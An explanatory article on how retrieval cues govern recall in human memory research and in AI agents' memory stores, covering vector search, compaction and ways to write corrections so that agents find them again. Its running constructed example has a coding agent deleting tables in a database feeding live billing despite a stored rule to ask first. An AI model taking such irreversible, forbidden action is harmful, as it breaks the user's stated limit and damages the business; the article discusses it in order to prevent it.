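# Retrieval cues and safety lessons in AI agent memory

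## How memories are found again, in people and in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and send messages during a task. Many agents now keep notes from one session to the next. Some of these notes are safety lessons, which are stored rules, constraints or past corrections meant to prevent later harm. Agents often repeat a mistake even when they have a stored note about it. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1960s. A person can have a memory and still not recall it, because recall depends on the cues present at the time and on how well they match the way the memory formed.

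In a constructed example, a coding agent maintains a small company's systems. It changes a table in a database called "reporting", a name that suggests a short outage would do little harm. The user tells the agent that the database feeds live billing and that it must never change it without asking. The agent saves that rule in a note. Weeks later, in a new session, the user types "clear out old tables so the dashboard loads faster". The old tables are in the reporting database, but the user is thinking about a slow web page and mentions neither the database nor billing.

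The note is still in the store, word for word. If the agent deletes the tables anyway, an engineer investigating the missing invoices will quickly find the rule and may well conclude that the agent ignored it, but it is just as possible that the model never received the rule.

### Available and accessible

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished a memory's availability from its accessibility. A memory is available if it still exists in storage in usable form, and an available memory is accessible if the person retrieves it with the cues present. When people failed to recall a word from a list they had heard a minute earlier, a common explanation was that its trace had decayed or that later words had pushed it out. Tulving and Pearlstone suspected that many of these words were intact but that people could not find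 them.

They tested 948 high-school students in the Toronto area and kept the records of 929. Each student heard one recorded list of words, grouped by category. Each category name came before its words, such as "four-footed animals" before "cow" and "rat", or "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The researchers told the students to remember the words but said they did not need to remember the category names. There were nine kinds of list, with 12, 24 or 48 words in total and one, two or four words per category. For the recall test, half of each class got booklets with numbered blank lines, while the other half got booklets with the category names in their original order and blank lines beside them.

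Students given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, although the difference was not statistically significant on the easiest one (12 words in three categories). The advantage grew as the lists got longer and shrank as the categories got bigger. It was largest for 48 words in 48 categories, where students recalled 19.8 more words with the cues than without them (roughly 35 against 16, a gain of 126%).

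Only the test conditions could have caused this difference. The two halves of a class had sat in the same room, heard the same tape and received the same instructions, and nobody knew which booklet was coming. The groups were treated differently only once they opened the booklets. By then both had the same material in memory, apart from chance differences between people, so better storage can't explain the higher score.

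Guessing explains little of the benefit of cues, although anyone who sees the category name "weapons" may write "bomb". Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the 24-word list with four words to a category, which had the smallest significant gap between students with and without cues. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words. Published norms of word association put the chance that a guess would match a list word at about 5%, so guessing accounts for only about 0.16 of the 1.7-word gain in correct words.

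The experimenters also split the score into two factors:

words recalled = categories recalled × words recalled per category recalled

The cues raised only the number of categories from which students recalled anything. In lists with more than one word per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each of those categories, with or without cues. The students with blank lines missed whole categories instead of remembering every category less well. For example, it did not occur to them that the list had included any weapons. The deleted tables fit this pattern, since an agent that lacks the billing note does not consider billing at all, rather than half-remembering a rule and then overriding it.

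At the end, everyone took a second test with the category names. Students who had been given the names on the first test scored almost the same as before (21.20 words on average, against 21.17). Students who had first worked from blank lines improved on every list except the easiest, though they did not quite catch up. Tulving and his co-author put little weight on this last comparison, because the first test may have changed what the students had in memory.

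Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, describes a study in which people spent an hour a day trying to name their old schoolmates and were still producing new names after ten hours. Those names must have been in memory during the first hour, so failing to recall something is poor evidence that it is gone. With people, the evidence cannot get much better than this, because nobody can inspect a person's memory directly. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an online teaching module, says that all anyone can know is what a person manages to retrieve.

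### Why a cue has to match

Category names helped, but the students had heard those names along with the words, so it was unclear whether any strongly related word would have worked as well. In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, Thomson and Tulving (1970) contrasted two views on this question. Under associative continuity, "white" should help people recall BLACK from a list, whatever else was going on when they learned it, because most people who see "white" think of "black". Under encoding specificity, a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person encoded with the memory.

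Thomson designed the experiments to prove Tulving wrong, which counts in their favour because the results supported Tulving. Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that Tulving, his supervisor, had rated Thomson's knowledge of memory research at about −3 on a scale from 0 to 10. He decided to challenge Tulving's arrogance, found what looked like a foolish claim in a forthcoming paper and spent three months designing and running experiments to expose it.

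For each word to be remembered, the experimenters picked a strong cue and a weak cue from word association norms. On average, 42% of people respond to the strong cue with the target word, compared with 1% for the weak cue. For the target BLACK, the strong cue was "white" and the weak cue was "train". In Experiment II, six groups worked through lists of 24 words. Some groups always studied each word with its weak cue and got the same cues back on the first two tests, which taught them to rely on the pairing. The test then changed without warning. Other groups studied the words alone.

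| Studied with | Tested with | Mean words recalled, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cue | The same weak cue | 18.3 |
| Weak cue | No cue | 7.1 |
| Weak cue | Strong cue, not studied | 5.4 and 5.5 |
| No cue | No cue | 11.0 |
| No cue | Strong cue, not studied | 16.8 and 16.3 |
| No cue | Weak cue, not studied | 10.3 |

"White" is a good cue for recalling BLACK when people have studied BLACK on its own. When they had studied it as part of "train–BLACK", "white" helped no more than having no cue. Weak cues that had been present during study, such as "train", brought back more than three times as many words.

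The evidence is more mixed than this table suggests. In Experiment I, which lacked the training lists, strong cues partly helped people who had studied with weak ones. They recalled 13.9 words, against 10.7 with no cue and 19.0 for people who had studied the words alone. Thomson and Tulving thought that some students had ignored the weak cues, so they added the training. They also worried that the sudden switch in Experiment II had merely confused people, so in Experiment III they mixed both kinds of cue on one test and labelled them "old" and "new". People recalled 73% of the words with the weak cues they had studied and 33% with new strong ones. But when people had studied with strong cues and got weak ones at the test, recall fell to 3%, and the principle does not explain why the swap should hurt so much more in that direction. Thomson and Tulving conceded that the evidence favoured their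 hypothesis only on balance.

In 1975, Leo Postman reported experiments in which strong cues did help people who had studied words with weak ones. James Nairne has argued that the match between cue and memory matters only because it tends to single out one memory from others, so a small, distinctive overlap can work better than a large, common one. A cue weakens as more memories become attached to it, which psychologists call cue overload. The strict version of the principle, that no cue can work unless the person encoded it, therefore looks too strong. The modest version, that a cue from the original occasion usually works better than a merely related one, is enough for an argument about agents. It held in all three experiments, though only narrowly in the first.

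In 1973 Tulving and Thomson reported an extreme case, in which people failed to recognise words they had just written but could recall them when given the original cues. *Encoding specificity revisited* (Hannon and Craik, 2001) describes the procedure. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER. Later they saw "lake", wrote down six words that it called to mind, and often wrote "water". They were then asked to circle any of their own words that had been on the study list, and they circled only 24% of those that had. When given "whisky" and the other original cues, they recalled 63%. The effect varied widely, from words that nobody who wrote them recognised to words that were recognised more than half the time. Koriat compares the failure to walking past an acquaintance in a place where one never sees them.

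People also encode details that nobody asked them to remember. In a well-known experiment by Godden and Baddeley, which Koriat cites, divers learned word lists on land or underwater and recalled them better in the same surroundings. The divers had encoded their surroundings along with the words, and those surroundings later served as a cue. An agent's notes don't include this kind of incidental context unless someone designs the system to record it.

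### The parts of an agent's memory

The core of an agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The billing rule can affect that output only if it is in the context window, or if training has built something like it into the model.

The harness is the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and manages memory. When the agent lists the tables in a database, the model only writes the command. The harness runs it and puts the result into the context. The harness also adds other information to the context, following rules that its developers wrote.

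The memory store keeps records outside the model between sessions. These records are mostly plain natural-language text, according to *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares human and machine memory. Agents with longer context windows still need a store. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window lets the model work with more text at once, but does not carry anything over to the next session or pick out the relevant lines from months of history. It also costs more to run.

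When a long session outgrows the context window, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a shorter summary. If the user's correction exists only in the conversation, the agent loses it unless the summary includes it. Compaction does not affect records in the store. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested memory in coding agents and found that the summaries dropped every fact the experimenters had planted, while the store kept them all.

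Getting a record back out usually means a search. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), the most common kind of store is a vector database, which works as follows. When the harness saves the billing note, an embedding model turns the text into a long list of numbers. When a search starts, the same model turns the query into another list of the same length. The harness then scores each record by its embedding similarity to the query, which is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

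cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the list for the query and m is the list for the record. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the product of their lengths as vectors makes the score depend only on direction. A score near 1 means the embedding model places the two texts close together. The harness ranks the records by score and returns the k highest, which engineers call top-k retrieval.

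Suppose that k is 3 and that the query is the user's sentence about old tables and the dashboard. The store holds a note about slow charts on the dashboard, one about when to delete temporary tables and one about the user's dislike of long loading times. All three resemble the query more closely than the note about a billing rule does, so the billing note comes fourth and isn't retrieved. For this task, that has the same effect as deleting it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents use outside storage, says that in general, when a search misses the right records, the system behaves as though it never remembered them.

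Where the query comes from matters as much as how the search works. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes the design of a personal agent, observes that a person looking up a document types a question, while an agent searching its memory for past decisions and preferences has to base the query on a guess about the state of the task. A harness can run a search before the work begins, using the user's first message, so that the model sees established constraints before it can break them. The agent can also search as it works. Most production systems do both, according to *SemaClaw*.

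In the example, the first search can use only the sentence about the dashboard. A few steps later, the agent opens the database and the word "reporting" appears on the screen. That word is a much better cue because it comes from the original correction, but it helps only if a search runs at that moment.

The knowledge that training leaves in the model's parameters is another kind of memory, and it seems to have the same gap between availability and accessibility. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that an added cue could get language models to produce words they had failed to produce in all 21 attempts. This result raises a version of the guessing problem, since the model may have retrieved the word or may have worked it out by looking for something that fits both the definition and the cue. An ordinary correction in a conversation does not change the parameters, however, so the agent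 has to retrieve the billing rule from the store.

### Where the comparison holds

The human terms carry over to agents fairly well, with exceptions that matter in practice.

| In people | In an agent | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding an event | Writing a record | People take in the surroundings without trying; a record contains only what the writer put there |
| Availability: the memory still exists in usable form | The record still exists in the store in usable form | Anyone with access can open the store and check |
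| Accessibility: the person retrieves it under the cues present | The harness brings it into the context under the current query | Developers choose the search method and can change it overnight |
| Retrieval cue | A query, or an event that starts a search | An event on the screen is not a cue unless the software or the model acts on it |
| Encoding specificity | The query resembles the record's text or labels | A fixed formula measures the resemblance |
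| Forgetting | Deletion, overwriting, pruning or compaction | Nothing fades by itself |
| Coming to mind | The record's text enters the context window | The model can read a rule and still not follow it |

Human forgetting has several causes, and psychologists still debate how much each contributes. Wixted (2004) lists interference from other learning and inadequate retrieval cues, and includes decay as a possible contributor again after decades of near-universal rejection. A text file does not decay, so the billing note reads the same a year later, and if it is missing, some process removed it. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, even defines forgetting as an operation that developers build in deliberately to clear out old or mistaken content. This makes a lost record easier to trace than a lost memory, but it also adds a risk that people do not face in the same form. A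 rule about a rare accident may go unread for months, and a clean-up routine that scores records by use would give it a low score and could delete it.

Developers sometimes keep a record but deliberately make it inaccessible. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) treats what to store and what should influence the next answer as two separate decisions. Its system keeps old observations but filters out those that later ones have replaced. In one set of comparisons, the version without this filter scored lowest. Hiding stored material can therefore improve an agent's answers, but it complicates the use of safety lessons because the filter must distinguish outdated facts from old rules that still hold.

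People design the search in an agent's memory, so it can fail in quite ordinary ways. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, includes a case about a woman called Amara, who writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system answered "maybe" when the right answer was no. The search had returned a record that she wrote "only during certain visits to places", although the store held enough to recover the real condition. The record was on the right topic but didn't mention her hometown, the detail needed to answer the question. A warning such as "Be careful with the reporting database" would fail in much the same way.

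*Memory Tax* (2026) measured accessibility more systematically. Its method resembles the second test that the Toronto students took, except that the search can be repeated any number of times. The researchers counted how many rounds of retrieval it took to recover all the records that a question required. Systems that rewrite history into tidy memories answered fewer questions in full in the first round than a plain search over the raw history did. The rewriting had split evidence across records, mixed it with unrelated material or changed its wording. These changes preserve the information but move it further down the ranking, so an agent that searches only once will miss it.

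Some designers have borrowed directly from psychology. *RippleMem* (2026) cites Tulving and Thomson's 1973 paper for its first step, which extracts several kinds of cue from a query and searches by meaning, exact words and details of the original episode. A controller then checks the results and decides whether to continue searching from them. This is closer than a single ranking to how a person works back to a street name through a string of acquaintances.

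In one respect, the usual embedding search is closer to the theory that Thomson and Tulving argued against. It scores how similar two texts are in general, using patterns that the embedding model learned long before anyone wrote the note. It has access only to the text of the record, not to the occasion itself, so the encoding principle applies literally: if the writer mentioned the dashboard, a query about the dashboard has something to match, and if not, only the user knows about the connection. A person's memory of BLACK includes "train" because the word was there at the time, whereas an agent's record includes it only if somebody writes it down.

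The comparison between people and agents is weakest after retrieval. In the word-list experiments, a student succeeded by retrieving a word and writing it down, but an agent that retrieves a rule must still follow it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory makes agents too ready to go along with their users, traced the cause of each wrong answer. Across three memory systems, 61–62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant record, so better search alone would leave many errors in place. The share depends heavily on the task and the system. On questions where a memory conflicted with the evidence, more than 95% of two systems' failures happened at retrieval. The benchmark scores answers to questions, not obedience to rules, so its percentages are of little use for estimating how often an agent would disregard a billing rule.

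### From correction to behaviour

For the billing rule to protect the billing system, four things have to happen in order.

1. The agent or the harness writes the lesson down. A correction that stays in the conversation is gone when the session ends, and a vague note may be useless even if it survives.
2. The record stays in the store, in a form that still contains the rule, through every clean-up and rewrite between the correction and the new request.
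3. The harness or the agent brings the record into the context before the agent deletes anything.
4. The model follows the rule, which here means that it stops and asks.

The chance that the lesson works is the product of the chances of success at each link, counting only the cases that got through the previous link. If each of the four links had a 90% chance of success, an invented figure, the lesson would work about 66% of the time. If one link is very weak, the lesson will rarely work, however strong the others are. In the evaluation that *Delivery, Not Storage* reports, coding agents with a well-filled store almost never consulted it voluntarily. Better-written notes would barely help an agent that relied on voluntary searches in that setting.

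The third link includes a deadline, unlike most memory research. Koriat notes that in nearly all memory experiments the experimenter asks the question, whereas in daily life people often have to remember without being asked. When this concerns something they meant to do, psychologists call it prospective memory. One illustration is the smell of a burnt cake, which is an excellent cue but comes too late. An agent is in the same position if it finds the billing rule only while writing its report on the deleted tables, or if it recites the rule perfectly but only when someone asks whether it has any rules about the reporting database.

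An agent can also do the right thing without the lesson. It may ask before deleting tables because the harness requires confirmation for every deletion, or because its training made it cautious about anything irreversible. Behaviour that satisfies the lesson, whether or not the agent retrieved it, is called compliance. Compliance is welcome, but it isn't evidence that the agent used the lesson, and the next request may involve a change that looks harmless and doesn't trigger the same caution. To find out whether the lesson affected what the agent did, someone has to check each link separately. This is easier for the engineer with the missing invoices than for a psychologist, because the engineer can inspect the memory store directly. If the harness keeps logs, they will also show whether a search ran, what query it used, which records came back and whether the billing rule was in the context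 when the model wrote the command to delete.

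## Writing a correction so that a later situation can retrieve it

People word a correction for a listener who can see what they see. Suppose the user in the billing example said, "No, that one feeds live billing. Never change it without asking me." The reporting database was open and the agent had just changed a table, so both knew what "that one" meant. If the agent saves only these words, it loses the name of the database and the change that prompted the correction. A later search can then find the note only by its mention of billing or of asking permission.

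### Turning a correction into a record

The agent should write the record while the conversation is still in the context window, because the conversation contains the missing details. Writing the record takes five steps.

1. State what the agent must do or must not do, in words that make sense to a reader who never saw the conversation.
2. Give the reason, so that a later reader can tell what harm the rule prevents and whether it is out of date.
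3. Write down the conditions and exceptions that the user gave, without inventing any.
4. Name the person who made the correction, add the date and keep the exact words. A rewrite can drop a qualifier, and the original lets someone restore it.
5. List the later situations in which the rule should come back.

For the reporting database, the result might look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
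|---|---|
| Rule | Before changing anything in the database "reporting", ask the user and wait for an answer. |
| Reason | Live billing depends on this database, despite its name. |
| Conditions | Any command that alters, moves or deletes data or tables, including clean-up and performance work. |
| Exceptions | The user gave none. The rule does not cover reading. |
| Source | The user, 3 March, after the agent changed a table. "No, that one feeds live billing. Never change it without asking me." |
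| Bring back when | The task involves old tables, disk space, slow dashboards or reports, or restoring a backup; the agent connects to "reporting"; the agent is about to run a command that changes it. |

The last row is the hardest to write. "Slow dashboards" is easy to think of here only because the example includes the later request. On 3 March, the writer would have to think of it by asking what else uses the database and why somebody might want it changed. Reporting databases usually supply dashboards, and people complain when dashboards are slow. Such a list will always miss some requests, so it also needs entries that don't depend on guessing a user's words, such as the name "reporting", which will appear in the agent's connection command whatever the user asked for.

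### Storing the moment before the mistake

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, describe a system that automates much of this. It starts from a trace, the log of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. It spots corrections partly by looking for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead" in the user's replies, and uses a language model for unclear cases. The system groups successive corrections by the same person until that person accepts the result, because someone who corrects the same thing three times usually wants only the final version. A language model then turns each group into a short instruction.

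For every rule, the model must also identify the point in the trace where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. If the rule concerns a particular tool, that point is the step before the failed call. The system stores a link from that step to the rule. Later, it compares the agent's current situation with the stored steps and delivers the linked rule when one matches.

In the billing example, the step to store is the moment when the agent had opened "reporting" and was about to change a table. When the agent opens "reporting" again weeks later, this time to delete old tables, the situation resembles the stored step even though the user's requests are different. The search no longer has to connect a dashboard with billing. The stored step has the same role as "train" had for BLACK in the word-list experiments. However, it captures only the way the mistake happened once, and a clean-up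 script that deletes the same tables without opening the database by name may not resemble it at all. A written list of other situations can cover some of the other ways the mistake could happen.

Decision Context also separates content rules from format rules. Content rules, such as which revenue figure to use for enterprise customers, tend to share some meaning with the requests they apply to, while format rules often share none. For example, a user may want "USD" next to every amount, but an embedding model would not place a request for a report on Beta Inc. near a rule about currency labels. The system therefore supplies format rules at the start of every task and searches only for content rules. Many safety lessons have the same problem as format rules. "Ask before doing anything irreversible" has no particular subject, so better wording will not make it resemble the requests it applies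 to.

The record's source matters when people disagree. If two people have given conflicting rules, Decision Context applies the rule of the person making the current request. If that person has no rule on the matter, it applies the rule supported by more corrections, and if there is no majority, it applies neither. This works well for preferences about reports, but it could be dangerous for the billing rule. If a colleague had once told the agent to stop asking about database changes, the agent would follow that rule whenever the colleague made a request, and the company's invoices would lose their protection. A safety record should therefore state whom the rule applies to as well as who asked for it.

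The same paper includes evidence against showing the model the reason for a rule. Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested a version that added a one-sentence justification to each rule. On every model they tried, it scored about the same as the bare rule or slightly worse. They think a model that sees the reason starts to judge the rule and sometimes overrides it. The reason can still be useful in the store, where it gives a search more text to match and helps a maintainer decide when to retire the rule. The harness can leave it out of what it sends to the model.

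### What DC-Bench measured

To test the system, Vahdat and Vaezipoor built DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios in which an agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. For each scenario they ran an agent with simulated tools and wrote corrections to its behavior. The corrections concern one company, Acme, and the test task concerns another, Beta, so the agent has to apply the lesson to a new subject. Every scenario starts with an empty memory store. A GPT-4 judge scores the output against a weighted checklist, and automatic checks set the score to zero if the agent breaks a fixed constraint, for example by calling a source the scenario forbids. The compliance figure is the average score over five runs per scenario.

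Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10% with no memory. It scored 12% with Mem0 and 15% with Zep, two existing systems designed mainly to store facts. The researchers then compared five designs of their own, each more elaborate than the one before.

| Design | Main additions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| doc_naive | Retrieves raw pieces of past traces | 55% |
| doc_chunk | Labels the pieces and identifies corrections | 63% |
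| hybrid_raw | Links steps, people and evidence in a graph; looks up evidence after tool calls | 70% |
| lucid_dc | Extracts rules from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% |
| forge_dc | Compiles corrections into rules; adds trigger links, conflict handling and delivery in stages | 95% |

Better-written lessons may not explain the 40-point rise. Most steps changed several things at once, and the paper acknowledges that the sequence cannot separate their effects. The last step alone changed the wording of the corrections, the material that the search compares, the treatment of disagreements, when a rule arrives, and where in the context it appears. Any of these could account for much of the final 13 points.

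The rise in average compliance from 70% to 82% came mostly from ten scenarios that require the agent to learn from its own errors, such as a tool call that fails and then works on a retry. Compliance on those ten rose from 0% to 78%, which accounts for about 11 of the 12 points. The earlier designs did not search for that kind of lesson, so the gain has little to do with how corrections were written.

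Another test in the paper comes closer to isolating the effect of a lesson's form. The researchers left the whole original conversation in the context window, so the agent could see the corrections without searching. On 54 suitable scenarios, compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when the system added its compiled rules. Here too, the agent's own errors probably explain much of the difference, because on the ten scenarios involving them, the conversation alone scored 0% and the full system scored above 80%. If all ten were among the 54, they would account for roughly 15 of the 21 points, leaving a gain of about 6 points from rewriting what a person had already said.

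The final score stayed high across six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at 93–97%, but two scenarios still scored zero in all five runs. The same team designed the benchmark, the scoring checklists and all five systems, so an independent test would be more informative than testing another model on the same 71 scenarios.

### Adding a scene to the fact

The billing record keeps only details that bear on the rule. *Drawing on Memory* (Stern and Nadel, 2026) tested whether an agent remembers better if it also writes a vivid scene. The idea came from research showing that people recall a word better after drawing it than after writing it down, apparently because drawing forces them to settle on specific details.

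The agent stores each fact twice, as a structured note and as a short scene. For a user who raised $200 at a church bake sale and finished a 5K charity run in 35 minutes, the scene is a corkboard where a race bib showing the time is pinned beside a church bulletin with the sum circled. The scene ends with a warning that it is a memory aid, not evidence. When a question arrives, the agent looks for both entries and reconstructs the scene before it answers.

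The control agent used the same format for facts and the same test of what was worth storing, but wrote no scenes. Both agents worked through LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 4,575 chat sessions and 100 questions about them. On the 99 questions scored for both, the agent with scenes got 73.7% right and the control got 53.5%. The agent with scenes correctly answered 22 questions that the control got wrong, and missed two that the control got right.

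The gain depended on the type of question. It was 40 percentage points for questions about the order of events, 30 for questions that combined several sessions and 25 for facts that had changed over time. There was no gain for facts from a single session, where both agents scored 75%. A one-off safety correction looks most like a single-session fact, but that result comes from only 20 questions, and its confidence interval runs from a 15-point loss to a 15-point gain. A lesson that the user has revised several times might benefit more, because the agent has to work out which version is current.

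Stern and Nadel can't tell whether the scenes helped when the agent wrote them, when it read them back, or both. They describe two experiments that would separate these effects, but they ran neither. In one, the agent would write scenes but not see them when answering. In the other, it would store facts without scenes and receive the scenes with the question. The control agent also wrote less, about 275 tokens (word fragments) per session compared with 631 for the agent that wrote scenes, so a plain note of the same length with the same dates might have worked as well.

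Invented scenes cause a further problem in safety records. The agent made up the corkboard to hold the facts together, but later situations can repeat only what was really there. An invented detail therefore gives a search nothing reliable to match, and someone might mistake it for a condition of the rule. Stern and Nadel's version for coding agents avoids this by tying the scene to real file paths, function names and error messages, which suits the billing rule much better. So far they have tried it in only four manual pilot tests. In those tests, the agent reliably ignored an instruction to load the new note-taking method and used its usual one until the researchers put the whole method into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation). A team that designs a good record format should therefore check that its agent uses it.

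### How general to make the lesson

A rule about the reporting database, even if stored perfectly, would not help if the next accident involved a server called "test" that customers had started to use. A broader lesson, such as "check what depends on a system before changing it", covers both cases but has less in common with any particular request. Psychologists have studied this trade-off by teaching people a solution in one setting and testing whether they use it in another.

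In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) set students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Before seeing the puzzle, the students memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test. In one, a general needs his whole army to take a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads. He sends small groups down different roads, and they arrive together.

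When the instructions mentioned that one of the stories might give a hint, 11 of 12 students (92%) solved the puzzle. Without that sentence, 3 of 15 (20%) did. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person in 15 made the connection unprompted. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 points, so most students who got no hint had the lesson in memory but did not retrieve it.

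Students did better when they had memorised only the fortress story. In that experiment, 43% found the solution before any hint and 76% had found it by the end, although two of the early solvers had found it before they read the story. Bauernschmidt, who likens the task to prospective memory, repeated the comparison in the thesis *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students with a hint did significantly better.

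The students' comments show how a lesson can be too general. One who failed to solve the puzzle wrote that the story had shown "a unique way to attack a problem" by methods that were not obvious. Another, who had read a version in which the general learns of an unguarded road, concluded that the doctor would need new information too. Both statements are true, but they don't suggest how to treat the patient. "Be careful with databases" has the same flaw. Gick and Holyoak suspected that students also made the opposite error, because a memory test encourages people to store a story's exact wording at the expense of its general point.

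The purpose behind a solution also affected whether people could use it. In another experiment, some students read about a general who splits up his army in the same way, but to stage an impressive parade. Students who read either story knew that it might help. Of those who read about the attack, 76% produced at least part of the ray solution, compared with 49% of those who read about the parade and 8% of those who read no story. This is an argument for recording the reason for a rule, at least for cases that its wording doesn't cover. The bare rules that did so well on DC-Bench mostly had to carry over to a different company, which is a much smaller change than going from attacking a fortress to treating a tumour.

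Needham and Begg (1991) note that people in Gick and Holyoak's later experiments, reported in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), rarely applied a principle unprompted, even when the experimenter had spelled it out. Comparing two examples worked better. In the same experiments, students who read and compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to solve the ray puzzle than students who read only one, both before and after a hint.

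Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the comparison itself helped students solve the puzzle. Students read two matching stories, one about the general and one about a fire chief who has many people throw water on a blaze at once. Without a hint, 47% of the students who had to describe how the stories were alike solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of those who read the same stories but did not compare them.

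The benefit largely disappeared when half an hour of unrelated work came between the stories and the puzzle. After that delay, only 11% of the students who had compared the stories solved the puzzle unprompted, about the rate for people who have read no story. After a week the figure was 7%. With a hint, most students in the half-hour group could still use the stories, so they had not forgotten them. Agents usually need their lessons in similar circumstances, in a new session and after unrelated work.

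Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got 74% of students to solve the puzzle unprompted after a week. These students had studied three examples and answered detailed questions about the goal, obstacle and method in each. The researchers had also reworded the puzzle slightly to say that the rays must reach the tumour "all at once", a feature it shared with the stories. There were only 23 students, and the experiment does not show which change mattered most. An earlier experiment in the series gives some idea of the wording's effect, because among students who had studied in nearly the same way, 53% solved the reworded puzzle without a hint and only 18% solved the original. Someone writing a safety lesson can control how it is studied, but not how a user will naturally word a later request.

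Superficial resemblance can make up for much of this. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested psychology students whose textbook explained the ray puzzle and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students received a problem about using lasers to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb, with no hint that it related to the course. The solution was again to aim several weak beams from different directions, and 81% of them thought of it, compared with 10% of students whose textbook did not cover the ray puzzle. A laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. In a second experiment, both superficial and deeper similarities helped people think of the earlier case, but the deeper ones mattered more for using it once someone had pointed it out.

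For an agent, this suggests storing the lesson at two levels. The specific record keeps the names and commands that a later situation is likely to repeat. If a second, related correction arrives, the agent can compare the two and write a broader lesson beside them. For example, the user might also correct it for restarting the "test" server. Asking only how the incidents are alike may produce a vague answer, as it often did with students, who noticed that both stories had a hero. It is better to ask what went wrong each time, what made the action look safe, and what check would have caught the mistake. In both cases the system's name made it sound harmless, but something live depended on it. The broader lesson is therefore to look up what depends on a system before changing it, whatever its name suggests. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way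 to help people carry a principle over to new cases. It may not work as well for agents, since the evidence comes from students. The specific records should stay in the store either way, because the broader lesson contains neither "reporting" nor "test" and a search for either name would miss it.

### Doubts about the theory behind the record

Critics of encoding specificity have long called it circular. Nobody can directly check whether a cue matches a person's memory. A psychologist can conclude that the cue matched if it works and that it didn't match if it fails, so no result could count against the principle. Thomson and Tulving avoided part of this problem by deciding in advance which word appeared beside each target. But when unstudied cues worked better than expected, Thomson and Tulving suggested that some students had ignored the words beside the targets, which is the kind of explanation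 that worries the critics.

With an agent, an engineer can measure the match before the search runs. The engineer computes the embedding similarity between the billing record and each of a list of likely requests, then predicts which requests will retrieve the record. The prediction can fail, for instance because other records score higher. Measuring the match first removes the circularity, but it also makes the principle less interesting. A store that ranks by similarity alone is programmed to return the closest records, so no theory of memory is needed to explain why it does.

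The score doesn't show whether the real request will resemble any of those on the list, or whether resemblance is a good guide to relevance. The rule about "USD" shows that it sometimes isn't. Engineers can also make the test circular again by accident. If they add "slow dashboards" to the record after the tables are gone and then test it with the same request, the record will pass, but they will have learned nothing about the next request.

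The other doubt is whether people use their surroundings as cues. The best-known evidence that they do is an experiment with divers that Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley published in 1975. The divers recalled about 12 of 36 words when tested where they had learned them and between 8 and 9 when tested elsewhere. Jaap Murre published a repeat of the experiment in 2021 and did not find the effect. The original had fewer than 20 divers, and a study that small can easily exaggerate an effect.

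The wider literature supports a weaker claim. In 2001, Steven Smith and Edward Vela combined the results of many experiments on surroundings and memory. They found that returning to the original place had a reliable but modest benefit, averaging roughly 0.28 standard deviations. The benefit was smaller when people had other cues, such as links they had made between the words while learning or a good hint during the test.

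Developers should therefore be selective about the context they add to a record. Incidental surroundings helped the divers, but the human evidence suggests they are a weak cue when better ones exist. In a vector store, logging the time of day, the open windows and the previous ten commands with every correction would also shift the record's embedding away from the details that matter. The name of the database and the command that changed it belong in the record because any repeat of the accident is likely to involve them. The time of day belongs there only if the rule depends on it, such as when the user has forbidden changes during the nightly billing run.

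## Keeping a lesson when the agent's history is summarised

A well-written record protects the billing rule only once the agent has written it. If compaction comes first and the summary leaves out the rule, no cue can bring it back, so the agent can't retrieve it when it connects to "reporting".

### What compaction does to a conversation

A harness usually starts compaction when the history fills a set share of the context window:

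length of history ≥ α × maximum context length

In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, α is 0.9 by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Other services use a fixed token count, such as the default of 150,000 that AWS's *Compaction* lists for Claude models on Amazon's cloud. A language model usually writes the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option for developers to also keep the last few turns word for word, but that does not protect a rule from three hours ago.

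Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summarising histories of 100,000 tokens shortened them by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries of much shorter histories were about the same length, so a rule in a long session has to share the same space with more material.

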